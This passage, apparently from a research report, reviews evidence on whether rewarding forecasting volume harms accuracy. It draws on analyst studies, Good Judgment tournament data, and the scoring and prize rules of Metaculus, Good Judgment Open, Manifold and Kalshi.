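| Third | 0.24 | 32% | 74% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35% | 82% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 38% | 90% |

The rows that show this apparently large drop compare different analysts and different days. On 86% of the days in the data, the analyst issued only one forecast. Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore estimated how accuracy changed with the logarithm of a forecast's place in the day. The coefficient was −0.303 in the raw data, −0.225 after adjusting for factors such as experience and the age of the forecast, and −0.169 when they compared each analyst's forecasts only with that analyst's other forecasts. In the strictest comparison, between forecasts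 by the same analyst on the same day, it was −0.067, less than a quarter of the raw figure. At that rate, accuracy falls by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation between the first forecast of the day and the fifth.

Analysts also used less fresh judgement in their later forecasts of the day, more often repeating their old figure or moving towards the consensus. The hurried forecaster in the economic models similarly falls back on what everyone already knows. Investors seem to notice, because share prices react less to a revised forecast when the analyst has already issued others that day.

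Analysts do not forecast in random order. *Managing Decision Fatigue* (Jiao, 2022) found the same decline in data up to 2019, and also found that analysts deal with the most important companies in their portfolios first. Analysts may take more care over those companies, which would make their early forecasts better even if nobody got tired. Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results when they compared forecasts by the same analyst for the same company in the same year, and when they left out forecasts made just after a company announced its earnings. They acknowledge that only a random order could rule out every other explanation.

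They attribute the decline to mental fatigue, but the evidence for that theory in psychology is mixed, and a large experiment across many laboratories found no discernible effect. The cause matters for automated forecasters because a program does not get tired, though it may lose accuracy if its operator gives each forecast less computation. For people, the finding suggests that paying per forecast could do more harm than rewarding a daily streak, because it encourages them to make many forecasts in one sitting.

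### Analysts who follow more companies

According to Hirshleifer and colleagues, Clement (1999) found that analysts' forecasts were less accurate the more companies they followed, and more accurate the more experience they had and the larger their employer was. A plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that analysts who follow more companies research each one less. They are also less likely to ask questions when companies discuss their earnings with investors.

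Hirshleifer and colleagues included in their estimates the number of companies each analyst followed, and found that it had almost no relationship with accuracy. The coefficients ranged from 0.004 to 0.022, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Resources and workload*, a study of how the same pressures affect better and worse analysts, describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive.

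The effect of workload is hard to isolate, partly because analysts and their employers decide who follows which companies. If a firm gives its best analysts the most work, their greater skill could hide a harmful effect of workload. If it gives junior analysts long lists of minor companies, workload will look more harmful than it is.

### More questions or more updates

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency. The team's volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek government debt. They chose which questions to answer and could revise a forecast until the question closed.

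In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of these volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The average volunteer attempted 121 questions. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers compared each Brier score with other people's scores on the same question before averaging.

In the table, a negative number in the middle column means that the characteristic went with better accuracy.

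| | Correlation with Brier score | Correlation with number of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | +0.07 (not significant) | |
| Forecasts per question | −0.49 | +0.23 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Score on a reasoning test | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | −0.17 |

People who answered more questions were thus about as accurate as people who answered fewer. Their scores tended to be slightly worse, but this may have little to do with volume. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, and those volunteers answered fewer questions and forecast more accurately. Multiplying the correlations of team assignment with volume and with scores gives 0.05, so the teams alone could account for most of the 0.07 correlation between volume and worse scores.

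The near-zero result may combine two opposing tendencies. Forecasters who answered more questions spent less time on each, which was associated with worse scores, but they also revised their forecasts more often, which was associated with better scores. When Mellers and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, the number of forecasts per question and the time spent still predicted accuracy, but the number of questions did not.

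The correlation of −0.49 for forecasts per question is large for this kind of research. About a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy corresponds to differences in how often they forecast each question. However, the relationship disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question. Frequent updaters therefore did better mainly because they took account of later news, which makes their updates valuable to a sponsor who needs current probabilities.

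### Updates that change nothing

A reward that counts forecasts would also credit updates with no new content. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses data from all four years of the tournament, with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. It distinguishes how many distinct forecasts a person makes, how often they confirm an existing forecast, and how much they change it on average. Suppose someone enters 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. By the paper's definitions, this person has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points (the mean of 20 and 36).

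The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large revisions. A payment per forecast would reward confirmations and real revisions equally, even though confirmations were associated with worse accuracy and real revisions with better accuracy. A sponsor could decline to pay for confirmations, but forecasters could then collect the payment by moving from 25% to 26% and back.

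The project did not pay the volunteers for updating their forecasts, so their small changes were presumably responses to small pieces of news. If a sponsor paid for such changes, they might stop being a sign of skill.

The project's training programme is the closest thing to an experiment on updating. According to their article in Scientific American, the researchers randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour of training. The trained group then updated more often and in smaller steps, and was more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues found that the smaller steps accounted for part of the improvement. But the training also taught people how to use base rates and avoid common biases, so we can't tell whether more updating alone would have helped.

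### When the accuracy measure includes participation

Some measures of accuracy already reward volume. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) returned to the tournament to compare how well written explanations and simpler signs, such as activity, predict accuracy. For 990 forecaster records from the last three seasons, they multiplied each person's average score, relative to others on the same questions, by the share of that season's questions the person answered.

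With this measure, a forecaster who scores 0.3 and answers half the questions gets 0.15, while one who scores 0.2 and answers all of them gets 0.2. Answering more questions lowers the result for someone with a negative score, so the adjustment favours participation only by people who are better than average.

The number of forecasts per question had an average correlation of 0.52 with this participation-adjusted accuracy. Its correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts, each measured against the median of the eleven before it, was only 0.09. That correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 over the three seasons.

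The gap arises partly because averaging many forecasts removes much of the luck, which makes any correlation with skill larger. The adjusted measure also rewards participation and scores people day by day, so it includes the benefit of later updates. The individual comparison uses only the first forecast each person made with an explanation on each question. The 0.09 figure therefore comes closer to showing whether active people make better forecasts to begin with, and it suggests that they do, slightly.

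Another comparison in the same data gives a similar result. People who explained their forecasts on at least ten questions in a season averaged 0.13 on the unadjusted score, where zero is the average of everyone who forecast the same questions. Everyone who had explained at least one forecast averaged 0.06, which implies that people who explained forecasts on fewer than ten questions averaged close to zero.

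The length of an explanation had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast, but human readers rated longer explanations much higher, with a correlation of 0.62. A platform that used such ratings to reward quality might therefore reward forecasters for writing more, which is another kind of volume.

### Who forecasts more, and which questions they choose

The usual worry about these records is that able people forecast more, which would make volume look more helpful than it is. In the data of Mellers and colleagues, people with higher scores on the reasoning test updated more often but did not attempt more questions, so this worry applies much more to updates than to questions. Keenness is harder to rule out as an explanation, because someone who follows the news every day will probably both revise more and know more, whatever the platform rewards.

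Practice could also make people who answer many questions better forecasters. Mellers and colleagues argue that people could learn by doing in the tournament because they answered many questions and received regular scores. The link between the reasoning test and accuracy was weaker on the last 50 questions than on the first 50 (0.10 against 0.22), which would be expected if practice helped people with lower test scores catch up. But the questions had also changed, so this evidence is only suggestive. Atanasov and colleagues report that frequent updaters improved over time.

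Differences between forecasters persisted with practice. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when volunteers had attempted an average of 15. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions. This is a reason to require forecasters to answer some minimum number of questions, because even a modest number of answers helped identify people who would continue to do well.

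Forecasters' choice of questions is a harder problem. Comparing people on the same question corrects for its difficulty but not for why they chose to answer it. Suppose a specialist in African politics beats other forecasters by 0.4 standard deviations on 40 questions about Africa and is exactly average on 160 others. The specialist's average score is 0.4 on the first 40 questions but 0.08 on all 200. The score falls even though none of the forecasts has become worse and the sponsor has gained 160 forecasts of average quality.

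The tournament encouraged volunteers to choose questions this way. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so volunteers had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that average. The researchers left these substitute scores out of their analyses, but could not remove the incentive's effect on which questions people answered. People who answered a few questions in their best subjects may therefore look more skilled than people who answered nearly everything. That would hide some of the benefit of practice, or make answering more questions seem harmful when it is not.

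### Freely chosen volume and paid volume

The volunteers received a volume-based reward. Those who forecast on at least 25 questions in a season earned $150 in the first two seasons and $250 in the last two, regardless of accuracy. Every volunteer had the same offer, so nobody can tell from these data how they would have forecast without it.

The project also did not pay for most of the answers. The volunteers studied by Mellers and colleagues needed to answer 50 questions to qualify in both years, and they answered an average of 121. After they passed the threshold, the only possible reward for another answer was a higher rank on an accuracy leaderboard. The correlations therefore mostly describe people who continued by choice, and a forecaster who needs five more answers by Friday to collect $250 may behave differently.

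A future tournament could separate the two by giving all forecasters the same core set of questions and offering a randomly chosen half of them a payment for each additional question they answer. If the paid half scored worse on the core questions, that would show that the payment had drawn effort away from those questions. The sponsor could judge what it got for its money by the quality of the additional forecasts.

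The samples also leave out an important group, less active forecasters. Mellers and colleagues included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, and Atanasov and colleagues included only people who had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. Neither analysis would include someone who joined for the payment, entered 25 quick guesses and left.

### Calibration among active forecasters

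The analyst studies can't measure calibration, because analysts forecast a single figure rather than a probability. Mellers et al. and Karvetski et al. rely mainly on Brier scores, which combine calibration with resolution. Atanasov et al. also split the score into its parts.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years, an average of 173 forecasts each. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%, and the gap was largest for the most confident forecasts. As more information became available, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate, so forecasters remained well calibrated.

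Training and teamwork together reduced the overconfidence to 1%. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to these conditions, the evidence that they reduce overconfidence is stronger than any evidence in the records about the effect of volume. Moore and colleagues compared conditions and periods rather than heavy and light forecasters, but their results show that people can stay well calibrated while making many forecasts for a flat participation payment, at least when they also see their scores and compete for a place on a leaderboard.

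### More people on each question

For a platform that publishes a crowd forecast, the accuracy of each participant matters less than the accuracy of the combination. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of n forecasts then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ρ is 0.5 and σ² is 1, the variance is 1 with one forecaster, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. Most of the benefit comes from the first few forecasters, because adding more cannot cancel errors that everyone shares.

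Across 626 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved within a year, the crowd forecast's Brier score was 0.012 better for each doubling of the number of forecasters, measured a quarter of the way through the question's life. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a deterioration of 0.002, so the relationship could be due to chance. More of the popular questions also had nearly certain answers, which made them look easier.

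Tracking the same questions as they attract more forecasters avoids that problem. On 163 Metaculus questions that ended with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the crowd's Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. But the later forecasters had also seen later news, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of having more forecasters. Drawing random samples from the final forecasts on a question removes the difference in timing. On Metaculus, such samples became more accurate as they grew to about 100 people.

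These gains depend on newcomers adding information of their own. If later forecasters mostly copied the crowd, the range of the middle half of forecasts on a question should narrow as more people joined. On Metaculus, that range stayed at about 21 percentage points as the number of forecasters rose from eight to 32, even though the site rewarded participation. Some forecasters may still have copied, but copying does not seem to have become more common as more people joined.

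A volume reward can lower the average accuracy of individuals and still improve the crowd forecast. Suppose one forecaster's error has a variance of 1, and a reward attracts a second forecaster whose error is independent and has a variance of 2. The average individual variance rises from 1 to 1.5, but the variance of their mean forecast falls to 0.75. If the second forecaster copies the first, the crowd forecast does not improve. A volume reward probably helps most on questions with only two or three forecasters.

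When a question has plenty of forecasts, using only those from the people with the best records can improve the combined forecast. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each tournament question and kept the ten or twenty from the people with the best previous records. This often improved the average of the forecasts. It improved the median less often, because the median already limits the influence of poor forecasts. Selecting people this way requires a track record, which they defined as at least five scored questions in the previous season, so a sponsor still has to persuade newcomers to answer some questions before it knows whose forecasts to use.

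## How Metaculus and other platforms have rewarded participation

Forecasting platforms can't tell whose forecasts are good until people have made some, so most platforms reward participation in some way. Metaculus is the best-documented case because it has changed its rewards several times since it began around 2015 and has usually published its reasons. Most of the changes applied to everyone at once, so there is usually no comparison group under the old rules.

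### Points for almost any forecast

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked users by the points they had accumulated. Metaculus calculated the points for each question in two parts. One part depended only on the user's forecast and the outcome. The other compared the forecast with everyone else's, and its weight grew with the number of forecasters, n, in proportion to

log(1 + n/20)

This part therefore counted about 3.5 times as much with 200 forecasters as with 20. Both parts used proper scoring rules, so their sum was proper too.

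But users could earn points while knowing little. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, and a fourth forecasts 50%. The fourth person's log score beats the average of the other three by 0.15 whether or not the event happens. Similarly, someone who copies a crowd's mean forecast beats the crowd's average Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen write that users generally had to be both confident and wrong to lose points, so a user who wanted a high total had a reason to answer every question on the site.

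### The 2021 dispute

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2021) describes an argument about this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz considered including Metaculus forecasts in his weekly roundup of coronavirus news but disliked how the site scored them. Ross Rheingans-Yoo set out the objection in more detail. Both accepted that the rule was proper but objected that it gave users the wrong incentives about whether to answer a question and how hard to work on it. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. On PredictIt, a real-money market, people profit only if they know more than the other traders, so those who know nothing have a reason to stay out.

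In Alexander's version of the example, the hasty user picks numbers at random. This exaggerates how generous the points were, because random numbers are often both confident and wrong. On Metaculus's current scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast made with complete certainty scores 100, random probabilities would average about −44. Users in a hurry could earn points by copying the crowd instead.

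Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, responded by explaining the rule. Aguirre (2021) wrote in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* that thousands of people had by then made hundreds of thousands of forecasts on the site. According to Alexander's summary, he argued that more predictions make Metaculus more useful, so the rule deliberately gives a few points for an average forecast and many more for a good one. He also argued that people who answer questions only for the points do best by repeating the crowd forecast, which leaves it unchanged. The crowd forecast may then look more certain than it should, because a thousand people seem to agree on exactly 35.8%, and Metaculus was working on ways to prevent that.

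Copying the crowd's forecast is harmless only until there is news, because people who do so on many questions rarely come back to update, as Sempere and Lawsen observe. Their old forecasts slow the mean's response to news and can keep the median from moving at all. If 30 of 40 forecasts are old copies of 60%, the median stays at 60% even when the other ten people all move to 90%. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight in its median, though how well that works depends on how quickly old forecasts lose weight.

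Sempere and Lawsen also looked at the records of the ten highest-ranked users and found at least one who had done worse per question than the crowd forecast. One of the two researchers, himself in the top 50, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd without any thought. A high rank therefore did not guarantee that someone's forecasts were better than the crowd forecast, which Metaculus published for free. The top-ten user may still have been a good forecaster, since few individuals beat the crowd.

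Alexander found Aguirre's reply "a bit reassuring" but still felt discouraged from taking part, because his careful guesses would earn fewer points than a boring strategy he would never follow. Nobody seems to have measured this, but if many careful forecasters stayed away for the same reason, the rule could have made the crowd forecast worse even if the copies did no harm.

Sempere and Lawsen doubted that people would copy the crowd for long if they gained only personal satisfaction from the points. But a program can keep copying the crowd without that motivation, and Metaculus had started to offer prize money.

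### A bot that copies the crowd

Metaculus (2022) describes the prize rule it introduced for tournaments in April 2021. A forecaster's score for each day was

ln(f / m)

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and m is the probability the crowd's median gave to it. A day without a forecast scored 0. Metaculus averaged the daily scores for each question, added up the questions, and calculated the forecaster's "take":

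take = coverage × e^(total score)

Metaculus then divided the prize money in proportion to each forecaster's take. Someone who copied the median from the start of every question had a total score of 0 and a take of 1, which was enough to win money without adding any information. Metaculus calculated that a bot doing this would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have won most of the pool.

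In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the crowd forecast for a period at the start of each tournament question. It illustrated the effect with an example in which three forecasters and a bot that copies the crowd median compete for $1,000 on three four-day questions. The bot can't see the median for the first two days, so it waits to forecast.

| | Total score | Coverage | Prize | Prize if only the hidden days count towards coverage |
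|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | −0.23 | 83% | $108 | $149 |
| Forecaster B | 1.85 | 75% | $779 | $799 |
| Forecaster C | −0.89 | 67% | $45 | $52 |
| Copying bot | 0 | 42% | $68 | $0 |

Forecaster C earns money despite doing much worse than the crowd, because the exponential of a negative number is positive. The bot earns more than C unless the organizers count only the hidden days towards coverage. By April 2022, every tournament with a hidden period had used that rule.

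A slightly more sophisticated bot could forecast 50% on every yes-or-no question while the crowd's median was hidden, then copy the median once it was revealed. Metaculus's preliminary analysis of two tournaments suggested that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put such a bot in the bottom half, with very little prize money. A bot that made reasonable forecasts of its own before copying would presumably have done better.

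Metaculus notes that it could hide the crowd forecast all the time if it only wanted to reward accuracy, but it also wants to give the public accurate forecasts. It now hides the forecast for two or three days on most questions.

The exponential also gave some forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Metaculus based the rule on Kelly betting, a strategy for maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Forecasters who value prize money that way do best by being honest, but those who want the most money on average do better by exaggerating. Suppose the crowd says 50% and a forecaster believes 60%. An honest forecast multiplies the forecaster's take by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't, for an expected multiplier of 1.04. A forecast of 99.9% multiplies it by nearly 2 or nearly 0, for an expected multiplier of 1.20. The incentive to exaggerate is weaker when one forecaster's take makes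 up much of the total, because increasing that take then also substantially increases the total it is divided by.

### Separate rankings for breadth and depth

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two scores. For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores, so all the Peer scores on a question add up to zero.

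Metaculus ranks forecasters by their total Baseline score on one leaderboard and by their average Peer score on the other. It says the first suits people who like to answer everything, and the second suits people who study fewer questions closely.

The Baseline leaderboard still rewards volume. Metaculus reports that the average Baseline score across all resolved questions was +13 in November 2023, so an average forecaster who answered 100 more questions could expect about 1,300 more points. Metaculus designed the score this way because it wanted one score that users could "reliably increase with time, effort and skill".

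When a reader of the announcement asked about copying, Metaculus agreed that someone who always copied the crowd would get a high Baseline total. It said that hidden periods helped somewhat and that it would watch how users behaved. It was also considering a measure that excluded forecasts at or very near the crowd's figure. This would stop rewarding copying, but it would also exclude forecasts from people who had reached a similar figure through their own research.

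The Peer score replaced an earlier Relative score, which compared each forecaster with the crowd's median. Most users had negative Relative scores because the median is hard to beat. Many found this demoralizing, and Metaculus says it discouraged them from entering tournaments. With the Peer score, the average forecaster gets zero and many users have a positive average.

The easier comparison that made ordinary forecasters feel welcome also gave people a new reason to copy, at least after the hidden period. In the example with forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%, a fourth person who copies the 50% gets a Relative score of 0, the same as for a blank, but a Peer score of +15.

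#### Padding a short record with zeros

Metaculus tried three ways of ranking people by their average Peer score. The first was a plain average, which put extremely lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions at the top. The second required a minimum number of questions, which excluded anyone even one question short. When the minimum was 30, the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever Metaculus set the minimum, people who had exceeded it by 1 to 20 questions dominated the top ranks.

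The rule it adopted fills any record shorter than 40 questions with scores of zero:

ranking score = sum of Peer scores / (questions answered, or 40 if that is larger)

A forecaster who averages +60 on four questions gets 240/40 = 6. A forecaster who averages +20 gets 600/40 = 15 after 30 questions and the full 20 after 40.

The earlier rules failed because luck matters more in a short record. Suppose people with no skill get Peer scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 across questions. The table gives the standard deviation of their ranking scores, assuming the questions are independent.

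| Questions answered | Plain average | Padded to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Padding keeps nearly all lucky users with only four questions away from the top. But luck now has its largest effect at exactly 40 questions, so people who have answered only a few more may still appear near the top too often. Metaculus considers the problem solved, partly because nobody is excluded for being one question short.

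Because of the padding, any question with a positive expected Peer score improves a user's ranking until they have answered 40. After that, a question helps only if the user expects to score above their own average. Metaculus acknowledges that this may discourage some users from answering, and it has described two possible remedies.

One option is to let users decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question will count towards their average. They could then make rough forecasts outside their specialty without harming their ranking.

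A second option is to weight each Peer score by the share of the question's open time that the user covered. Suppose a user has averaged +20 on 40 questions and joins another halfway through, where they again do 20 points better than the others. The first half counts as zero, so they score +10 and their average falls to 19.8. With the weighting, it would stay at 20. This would remove the penalty for joining late, but also part of the reward for joining early.

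#### Rewarding updates

Both scores reward people for keeping their forecasts current, because Metaculus scores the forecast in effect at each moment. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A user makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, and the user receives the average, 27. If the user had left the forecast at 40%, the score would have been about −26.

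Metaculus chose this method because it wants to publish up-to-date probabilities. It recognizes that the method can give low scores to people with good judgement but little time. It has therefore considered extra leaderboards that use only each person's forecast at a single moment, such as the end of the hidden period or a tenth of the way through the question's lifetime. These would be fairer to people who forecast once and leave, but would give forecasters no reason to update.

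Metaculus also had to balance quantity and quality when it ranked people by their comments. Ranking by total upvotes would encourage people to write many poor comments, while ranking by average upvotes would discourage them from writing a second one. Metaculus instead uses the h-index, the largest number h for which someone has written h comments with at least h upvotes each. Someone with 100 upvotes in total would score 1 if they were all on one comment, 10 if they were spread evenly over ten comments, and 2 if they were spread evenly over fifty. A similar index would work less well for forecasts, because the score of any one forecast depends so much on luck.

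### Squared totals for prizes

Metaculus changed how it divides tournament prize money in March 2024. It now adds up each person's Peer scores, counting unanswered questions as zero, and awards prizes in proportion to the square of the total. People with negative totals win nothing. Metaculus usually gives less weight to questions that are closely related to others in the tournament, so a forecaster gains less by repeating the same prediction across them.

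Squaring the total score gives good forecasters a strong reason to answer every question. Someone who averages +10 has a total of 200 after 20 questions and 400 after 40, so answering twice as many questions quadruples their claim on the prize money. Under the old rule, doubling coverage with the same total score only doubled that claim. A forecaster who expects to do worse than the others now loses by answering more, but the old rule could still pay them for coverage.

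Squaring also reduces what a single copier can win. A copier with a total of 100 gets a ninth as much as a leader with 300, rather than a third. Squaring protects less against many copiers. Ten copiers with totals of 100 would have a combined claim of 100,000, compared with the leader's 90,000, so hidden periods are still useful.

Like other prizes that rise faster than the score, this one can reward exaggerated forecasts in a short contest. Metaculus calls it "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions. For tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus raised the minimum prize from $10 to $50 and gives the money from smaller prizes to people with higher scores. It did this to save administrative costs, but a forecaster with a small positive total may now earn nothing.

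### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. It prominently displays each user's average Brier score across all their forecasts. In its challenges, which are sets of related questions, it instead ranks users by how much they outperform the crowd, measured each day.

The forum post *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes this ranking as partly a measure of activity. A forecaster who is beating the crowd moves up by answering more questions and starting on the day they open. They can also gain a little by regularly lowering their probability that something will happen before a deadline as the deadline approaches. The post treats these updates as repetitive effort rather than talent, though they also keep the forecast current.

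The post nevertheless defends measures that combine activity with accuracy. In its example, Alice starts badly but practises a lot and becomes a good and prolific forecaster, while Bob is brilliant but leaves once he has a record to boast about. Alice has done more for the platform, though someone who wanted a single opinion on an important question would still prefer to ask Bob. The post also warns that if only relative accuracy counted, people near the bottom might give up, even though their forecasts still help the crowd.

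BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the site's software, takes a similar view. Responding to criticism from Sempere, BenRoesch wrote that getting people to forecast at all had been "a much, much bigger problem" than the incentive to pick certain questions. They expected to improve accuracy more by raising participation than by refining the scores. They also pointed out that people who copy others' forecasts gain nothing under the site's relative scores.

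The developer gave no figures, and a company that sells forecasting software has a commercial reason to encourage activity. But the claim is plausible for questions with very few forecasters.

Good Judgment Open also has the clearest case of a participation rule that could damage calibration. It counted coverage only until a question resolved, which can improve a forecaster's expected score for saying 74% when the true probability is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen looked for signs of this in a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's early probabilities were too high, which is consistent with the incentive, but they didn't think people had exaggerated on purpose. A single question is weak evidence, because forecasters may have misjudged Thai politics.

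Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had reported the problem to the sponsor of the original government tournament, but other participants had voted against correcting it. Its private platform for selected "Superforecasters" uses a proper scoring rule.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus avoids the flaw by averaging in zeros for the time left until the scheduled closing date. This confuses new users, who ask why they received so few points for being right.

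### Manifold's streaks and bonuses

Manifold rewards users with mana, its play money, for many kinds of activity. Besides the reward for daily predictions, it lists rewards of 5 mana a day for sharing a market and 100 a week for creating one. Keeping up a prediction streak for a year would earn a user about 9,000 mana.

On a prediction market, such rewards also affect the probabilities, because people with more mana can place larger bets and move prices further. A streak reward therefore gives active users more influence even if they predict badly. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* lists other ways to earn mana without much foresight, such as betting on tasks that users set for themselves or on questions whose answers are already in the comments. Accurate traders also gain influence by winning mana from others, but these rewards reduce that advantage.

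In 2024 Manifold reduced the supply of free mana. According to *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, subsidies and giveaways had made trading profitable on average, and the change brought it close to a zero-sum game. In *Why pivot*, SG explained to users on the company's behalf that Manifold was not working as a business and wanted to offer real cash prizes. It then had to treat mana as a liability because users might redeem it for money. A year later Manifold told investors that it had dropped the cash prizes and returned to play money because regulation and competition had changed. Manifold did not say in either explanation that rewards for activity had made the forecasts worse.

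Streaks remained valuable. One commenter on *New financial system* calculated that a paid subscription, which raised the rewards, would break even for someone who completed every weekly task and at least 28 of every 30 daily ones, and suggested that anyone less consistent should cancel it.

Manifold has also rewarded people for attracting traders to the markets they create. This encourages popular questions, whether or not they are useful. *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle*, a post from November 2025, complains that some markets appear in users' feeds because they are bad and cause arguments. It suggests a lower trader bonus for markets created mainly for fun, and extra money for good ones.

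Another user proposed paying the streak bonus only for trades on markets with fewer than ten traders. *Will Manifold Introduce an Incentive for Trading on Markets with Few Traders* says that many markets struggle to attract even five traders, and that in Manifold's data calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. The proposal would direct activity to the questions where another forecast helps most. But a careless trade also does more damage on a market with few traders, and someone who spends a minute a day keeping up a streak may well make one. Traders gave the idea an 8% chance of being adopted.

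### Calibration before and after a change

None of these platforms seems to have published its calibration before and after changing its rewards. Metaculus has a public track record page, but scores taken from it at different times are hard to compare. In the comments on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a reader tried to reproduce the crowd's overall Brier score of 0.126 and got 0.092, even after limiting the page to questions that had resolved by about the same date. The reader could not explain the gap, which is larger than many plausible effects of a new reward.

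*Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports a Brier score of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold, and says that Manifold's prices overestimate how often things happen. But the two sites ask different questions and combine forecasts in different ways, so the gap can't be attributed to streaks or bonuses.

Metaculus's records may allow a better comparison. Some tournaments already under way in March 2024 kept the old prize rule, while new ones used squared Peer scores. A researcher could match similar questions from the two groups that were open during the same months. The researcher would need to examine individual forecasts as well as the crowd median, because the median can stay well calibrated while many forecasters become careless.

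## Prediction markets and trading agents paid for activity

Manifold's traders risk only play money. On a real-money market, traders can lose money on careless forecasts, which may discourage them from trading carelessly even when the market rewards volume. How much this risk helps keep the price accurate depends on the size of the reward and on whether traders can earn it without taking a position on the event.

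### How trades become a probability

If a share pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Someone who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each share bought at that price. Buying uses up the cheapest offers, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% can buy No shares, which cost about 40 cents and pay $1 if the event doesn't happen.

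The price also depends on how much money traders stake on each belief. Suppose 100 people stake $100 each. Sixty think the event has a 65% chance, and 40 think it has a 10% chance. The two sides balance at a price of 60 cents, although the average belief is 43%. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that prices are reasonably well calibrated when the outcome is near but need not equal traders' average belief.

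Traders without information lose money on average. If the best offer to buy is 59 cents and the best offer to sell is 61, buying a share and immediately selling it loses 2 cents plus any fees. Uninformed traders also lose when better-informed people accept their mispriced offers, for example by buying at 61 cents just after news has made the event almost certain. The informed traders profit from these losses, so more uninformed money in a market gives other people a stronger reason to do research. This is the main economic argument for subsidizing trade.

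A subsidy spread evenly over all trading would go mostly to trades that add little information. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) analysed 1.2 billion trade records from Polymarket's first trading system, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. In the typical market with an estimate, about 45% of the price movement after a trade was permanent and the rest temporary. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* cites research attributing most of Polymarket's price discovery to a few percent of accounts.

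### What the exchanges pay for

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, pays traders directly for volume. Under its *Volume Incentive Program* (2025), traders in each market share a fixed pool of money in proportion to the number of contracts they trade. In Kalshi's example, a trader responsible for 10% of the volume in a market with a $1,000 pool earns $100.

Kalshi caps its volume reward at half a cent per contract, partly to avoid distorting prices. Since a trader won't accept an expected loss larger than the reward, the program should cause price errors of at most about half a percentage point. Buying and then selling a contract could earn up to a cent in rewards, which would be profitable only if fees and the gap between buying and selling prices totaled less than a cent.

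Kalshi also counts only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents. Without this limit, a trader could generate a million contracts of volume for $1,000 by buying at a tenth of a cent each. At 3 cents each, the same volume costs $30,000.

In a 2024 notice to its regulator, Kalshi wrote that an earlier version of the program aimed to "encourage trading, increase volume and enhance pricing efficiency". In the same notice, Kalshi reduced the rebates by about a quarter.

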